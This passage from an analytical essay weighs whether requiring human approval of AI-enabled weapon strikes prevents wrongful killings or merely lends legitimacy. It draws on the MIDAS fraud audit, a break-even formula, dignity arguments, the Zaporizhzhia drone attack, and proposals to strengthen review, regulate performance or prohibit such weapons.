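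Some evidence from civil life also suggests that human involvement makes the decision itself look more legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. The source of the data mattered far more, though.

### Whether people would mind if they knew

The claim that people hardly respond to the quality of oversight rests mainly on experiments about a nurse and some drivers. These measured blame, and acceptance may work differently. A person could blame a rushed officer as much as a careful one and still find the rushed procedure unacceptable. Someone who learns that the officer can't tell launchers from pipes might well withdraw support, but researchers don't seem to have told participants this in any experiment on lethal force before asking for their views.

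Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons presumably picture someone like Petrov, who had his own reasons to doubt the machine. People who endorse human approval for that reason care about how good the oversight is, but they assume it will be good.

The best reply is that the public seldom finds out how officers approve strikes. Armies rarely publish review times or refusal rates, so an army can get the same credit for a four-second review as for a ten-minute one, even from people who would care about the difference.

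If this reply is right, the premise still holds in practice, but the remedy is different. Telling people about the quality of review achieves nothing if they don't care about it. But if they care and don't know, a law could make armies publish how often their reviewers catch wrong targets planted as tests. The public's wish for a human reviewer would then become pressure for a competent one. Relying on public ignorance is also risky for an army, because one source talking to a journalist can make twenty-second reviews, like those reported in Gaza, widely known.

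### What a hollow review might still do

The least certain part of the argument is how often human review is nominal. Military rules permit nominal review, but that doesn't show how common it is, and there are conflicting accounts from Gaza and Iran.

A case from Michigan suggests that human review can matter a great deal. Crootof and colleagues describe a program called MIDAS, which the state used to find benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 percent of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed.

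The reviewers probably don't account for the whole gap. If 93 of every 100 accusations that reached them were false, they would have had to reject about 94 percent of the false ones, and none of the true ones, to lower the error rate to 44 percent. No reviewer in the experiments on AI advice did nearly that well, so the cases that humans saw were probably sounder to begin with. Even with human review, the state accused almost four innocent people for every five guilty ones, which is the kind of result Green has in mind.

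Review might also protect people just by slowing the machine down. This friction role works even if the reviewer has no judgment at all, because fewer attacks of every kind go ahead, but it depends on how long she takes. Nominal review provides hardly any friction, since an officer who spends four seconds on each attack can approve 900 in an hour, compared with six if she watches ten minutes of video for each.

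Human review that slows a system down can also do harm. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, questions the common assumption that humans and machines together outperform either alone, and asks whether putting humans into machine-speed systems compromises how those systems work. If a missile is heading for a ship, a slow reviewer could cause more deaths than she prevents.

Two other possible benefits are records and care. A record helps investigators, but a drone can log the time, place and camera picture of an attack without anyone clicking, so the click adds only a name. Knowing that her name is recorded might make an officer more careful, but care helps little when she has only two words on a screen to go on.

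### Comparing legitimacy with lives

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion compares public acceptance with prevented deaths, and the two have no common unit. One way to compare them is to estimate how many additional attacks public acceptance makes possible.

The hasty reviewer described earlier stops 5 of the 100 wrong attacks among a drone fleet's 1,000 proposals. Now suppose her presence makes the public tolerant enough for the army to use the drones a little more, so that they propose 1,060 attacks. The number of wrong attacks carried out is then about 101, and the requirement has done slightly more harm than good. In general, with *d* as the share of wrong attacks a reviewer stops and the machine's error rate unchanged, the requirement reduces wrong attacks only if

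growth in proposed attacks < 1 / (1 − *d*)

For the hasty reviewer the limit is a factor of 1.05. For the careful one, who stops 60 percent, it is 2.5. A weak reviewer can therefore do harm by making the weapon only slightly more popular, while a good one would have to make it vastly more popular. (Only additional attacks count. If the drones replace pilots who make just as many mistakes, using them more costs nothing.)

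Nobody has measured this growth, and it depends on what would happen without the requirement. If the government would use the drones anyway, even the hasty reviewer prevents a few deaths. If the public would otherwise have made the government give them up, the requirement is partly to blame for all 95 wrong attacks, minus any mistakes the army would have made with other weapons. Critics of the requirement tend to have the second case in mind and its defenders the first, which may explain much of their disagreement.

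### If letting a machine decide is itself a wrong

Many opponents of autonomous weapons object to more than mistaken killings. They think that letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person, even if he is an enemy soldier whom the army may lawfully kill. If they are right, requiring human approval could be worthwhile even if it never changed who died.

Crootof and colleagues separate two forms of this idea. In the strong form, a human's involvement makes a decision more humane just because she is human. In the weaker form, which they find perhaps more palatable, she has to do something for the person affected, such as consider his circumstances or let him contest the decision. The driver can't contest the decision from his truck, so she can only consider his circumstances.

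Nominal approval fails the weaker test, and it's hard to see why it should pass the stronger one. One complaint about machine killing is that it reduces people to data, a danger that Moffett (2026) sees in military AI generally in *Faster, not wiser*. An operator doesn't remove that danger by clicking to approve two words about a truck. At best, her approval puts a human name to the driver's death. A commander who sends out the drone can also put his name to it, and he has a better idea of what he is approving.

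Critics can object that the dignity argument asks too much, since artillery crews have long fired at map references without considering any individual, and few people think that every shell wrongs its victims in a special way. Its defenders have to explain how the drone differs. Perhaps the gunners decide to kill whoever is at a particular spot, whereas the drone's owner leaves open who will be killed and where. But then the wrong depends on how much the human left undecided, and an officer who approves the strike with no information leaves just as much undecided.

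The concern about dignity has limits, since, as Crootof and colleagues note, an incoming missile has no dignity that requires a human to decide about shooting it down. Where the targets are people, dignity strengthens the case against nominal approval. If a human's approval without real judgment doesn't remove the wrong, then a thousand perfectly accurate strikes contain at least a thousand wrongs, and the public doesn't notice them because the officer's involvement is reassuring.

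### Limits instead of approval

*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) also challenges the requirement, but from the opposite direction, arguing that armies can keep control of weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. Commanders exercise this control beforehand by limiting the weapon's use and targets and by tying each deployment to a definite human decision. Wood calls such weapons "will-extending" rather than "will-offloading" because they carry out what the commander has decided. Wood considers definitions of meaningful human control that require supervision at the moment of attack to be unacknowledged bans.

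Wood's example is a smart thermostat that keeps an office at what feels like 72 degrees Fahrenheit to its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. Under the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the owner seems to lack meaningful control, because the thermostat didn't respond to the moral reason that mattered. Wood thinks the owner had control and failed in a duty, possibly through forgetfulness. By the same reasoning, a commander who forgets that farmers in the area carry pipes has control of the drone and is responsible for the driver's death.

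A recent attack supports part of this view but also shows what it omits. Moffett reports that on 6 July 2026 Russia sent a group of drones, completely beyond their operators' control, to the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their developers had trained them to target fuel canisters, and they found some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

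Responsibility can be traced to whoever decided to treat every fuel canister as a target, a decision Moffett thinks likely amounts to a war crime. But restricting the drones to fuel canisters didn't protect the people nearby. A better list of targets might have kept the drones away from the petrol station, but it couldn't have prevented a drone from going off course.

Wood reasonably assumes that armies act in good faith, since rules are pointless for those who will ignore them. But an army acting in good faith would also give the approving officer the video and the ten minutes, so it isn't fair to compare honest limits with sham approval. Limits do have an advantage, because outsiders can check them more easily. An inspector can compare the drone's log with the permitted area and hours, but can't tell from any log whether an officer used her judgment.

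Limits and approval can also work together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses civilian AI agents, such as one that answers a researcher's email. It proposes that a person set the agent's rules in advance, including when it must hand a decision back, and then inspect its records and revise the rules. Under similar rules, a drone could have to break off and return the decision to the officer if people approached the truck or the picture was unclear. The officer would then get a few hard cases instead of many mostly easy ones, and might have time for them. This wouldn't help the driver if the software classified his pipes as rockets with high confidence, because the drone would never return that decision to the officer.

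Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever sets the rules must answer for what the agent does, even if not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. In the strike, the commander would therefore have to account for the driver's death even if nobody deserved punishment for it. The family would have someone to question, and the officer would not be made a scapegoat.

### Strengthen, replace or prohibit

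People who agree that nominal approval is worth little disagree on what to do about it. Some want to make approval meaningful. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment from a soldier's perspective, beginning with a Ranger platoon's long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. People can make the mistake in the title without software. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also focuses on whether the people who use military AI can exercise appropriate judgment.

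A stronger requirement would give the reviewer a minimum time, a recent picture that doesn't come from the targeting software, and the power to refuse a strike without her superiors simply handing the decision to someone else. A picture might have helped before the Minab school strike, since publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building, according to the reply to Maoz. Gaube and colleagues would add people to monitor the system's performance over days or weeks, and others to enforce the rules. The monitors might notice that the drone keeps confusing pipes with rockets, a pattern that an officer who sees one truck at a time can't detect. These measures would slow attacks, and even attentive reviewers would still miss many errors.

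Others would rather regulate how well the whole system performs. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve the case democratically before the agency could proceed. Crootof and colleagues point to railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already consider the machine, the people and the organization together. For weapons, this could mean a maximum error rate, tests in realistic conditions and limits on where an army may use them.

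This approach targets wrongful killing directly, and it lets an army remove the officer where she makes outcomes worse. But while regulators of medical devices can find out which patients died, the army that carried out an air strike may be the only party able to count the mistakes, and it has reasons to undercount them. Military secrecy would also obstruct Green's public review. Outside inspectors with access to classified records could help, if governments allowed them in.

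A third group wants prohibition. Robert Sparrow, whose argument about responsibility helped to start this debate, spoke to an interviewer in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). The article describes AI as already directing weapons "with minimal human oversight". Moffett cites a warning from the United Nations and the ICRC that the world is close to "crossing a moral red line" with the autonomous targeting of humans.

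The argument about nominal oversight isn't enough to show that armies should give up these weapons. One would also have to show that the weapons wrongly kill more people than whatever would replace them, or that letting a machine decide is wrong in itself. If a ban covered only weapons with no human in the loop, an army could escape it by adding a nominal overseer, as it could with the UN text. To prevent this, the ban would have to depend on what the weapon attacks or on what the human knows.

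The best choice probably varies with the weapon. An army that plans a strike on a building days ahead has time for real review, so there is little excuse for a nominal one. Against incoming missiles, tested performance and tight limits protect people better than an officer who can't react in time. The case for prohibition is strongest for weapons that target people. Limits on area and time work less well for these weapons, because a soldier who is a lawful target one minute may be wounded or trying to surrender the next.
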